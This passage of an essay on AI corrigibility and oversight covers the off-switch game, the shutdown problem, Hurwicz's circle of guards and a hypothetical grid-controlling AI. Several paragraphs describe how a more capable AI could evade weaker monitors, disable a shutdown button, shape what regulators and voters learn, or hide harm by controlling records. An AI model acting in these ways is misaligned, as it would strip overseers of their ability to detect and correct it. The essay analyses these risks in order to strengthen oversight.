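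Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The AI in their model is unsure what people want and treats a human decision to switch it off as information about that. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth either +10 or −8 to people. It can act at once or wait and let people stop it. If people always judge correctly, waiting is better, because they stop the action only when it is bad. If they sometimes judge wrongly, the AI has to weigh their mistakes against its own.

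| AI's confidence that the action is good | Expected value of acting at once | The AI waits only if people err less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 0.8% |

The more confident the AI becomes, the better people's judgment has to be before it defers to them. This is fine if the confidence is justified. But an AI with a wrong idea of what people want could be 99% sure of a terrible plan, and that is when correction matters most.

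Elliott Thornley returned to the shutdown button in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved that agents whose preferences meet some ordinary-looking conditions will often try to stop the button from being pressed or to get it pressed. He proposes dropping one of these conditions and training AIs to have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, while still preferring to do well in the time they have. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to change when it is shut down. It is still unclear whether developers can reliably train this into a very capable AI, and whether it would last through self-modification. Demski and colleagues describe the wider aim as getting the AI to trust people the way an agent trusts its successor, so that it doesn't want to interfere when somebody tries to modify it.

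AI companies have begun to write such requirements down. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027.

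A code like this is a reference, and Microsoft still has to train models to follow it, which is the part Soares and colleagues found hard. But it makes clear that people correct the controller. The chain of correction ends with them, even though they make mistakes and some of them cheat.

### Guards in a circle

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He remarks that infinitely many guardians are not usually available, yet many rules work reasonably well in practice, so something must stop the regress.

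He gives several explanations. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to discourage it in others. He thinks they exist but are rare. Voters can also act as the top guardians, because harmful officials affect them and they can vote out the officials' supervisors. Even selfish officials may enforce the rules if it helps their careers. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted the corrupt members, which also advanced the officials' careers.

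Hurwicz's neatest case is a circle of three guards. The first protects the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. No more guards are needed, and nobody is at the top. Like machines that monitor one another, this arrangement doesn't fit the assumption that correction runs one way. But Hurwicz says the circle works on the condition that being watched makes a guard behave truthfully.

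The argument depends mostly on that condition. Suppose a guard can take a bribe worth 100 and would lose 1,000 if another guard exposed him. He does better by staying honest if the chance of exposure is above 10%. Now suppose that only honest guards expose anyone. If all three guards are honest, each has a good reason to stay honest, but if all three are corrupt, nobody is exposed and each has a good reason to stay corrupt. Hurwicz makes a similar point about enforcement in general, that a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it. So at least some guards, such as intervenors or angry voters, have to be honest for other reasons.

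The circle of guards also does more to prevent cheating than to correct ignorance. Three honest guards who have never heard of the new compound will watch one another faithfully and still not stop it from killing people.

### When one guard is far more capable

If the grid AI is the first guard, it looks after the power stations, the operators watch the AI, the regulator watches the operators, and the AI audits the regulator.

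The chance of exposure drops first when the overseer is weaker than the AI. Under the Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used for oversight games, an overseer rated 400 points below the AI wins 9.1% of the time. If a win means exposing the AI, that is just below the 10% needed to make honesty the better choice in the example above. With a gap of 800 points, the chance is about 1%, and the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain to keep the AI honest.

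It also isn't clear what the penalty would be. Officials behave well partly because they don't want to lose their jobs. The nearest equivalent for an AI is shutdown, but a corrigible AI is supposed not to mind being shut down, so the threat can't deter it. The threat can deter an AI that does mind, but that AI also has a reason to disable the shutdown button. Designers therefore can't easily rely on both Hurwicz's incentives and indifference to shutdown. Shutting down a misbehaving AI still prevents further harm, but only after somebody has noticed the misbehaviour.

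If the operators can no longer tell what the AI is doing, the circle breaks. The operators still answer to the regulator and the regulator to the AI, but the AI answers to nobody, which puts the most capable member on top. Voters might repair the circle from outside, but they would need to vote freely, as Hurwicz assumes, and to know what happened. An AI that audits the regulator has a lot of influence over which of the regulator's mistakes, and which of its own, voters hear about.

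Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes to prevent the gap from opening. Before each round of self-improvement, the AI would have to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach, using drugs, implants or whatever else worked, and confirm with a test that people had caught up. If this succeeded, the guards would stay evenly matched and Hurwicz's condition would be much more likely to hold.

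Cortese acknowledges that software is far easier to modify than a brain, so the AI would spend most of its time waiting. The AI would also write the test of whether people had caught up, and they would be poorly placed to notice if it declared too early that they had. Cortese presents the proposal as a way to avoid needing a goal that survives repeated self-modification, but "wait for the humans" is such a goal. An AI that dropped it during one upgrade would leave everyone else behind within a few more upgrades.

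Another option is to make the guards' job easier instead of making them cleverer. Hurwicz mentions devices in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. They work equally well however clever the driver is, as long as there is no other way out. The box on the cable and the four-signature rule work the same way, and the keyholders don't have to outthink the AI to withhold a signature.

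The keyholders do have to know when to sign. In 2034 they add the new compound to the harm index because epidemiologists have compared hospital records from towns near the power stations with records from elsewhere. If the hospitals keep those records themselves, the comparison works however clever the grid AI is. But if they have handed record-keeping to the same AI, the epidemiologists may find nothing unusual, and nobody will ask the keyholders to sign.
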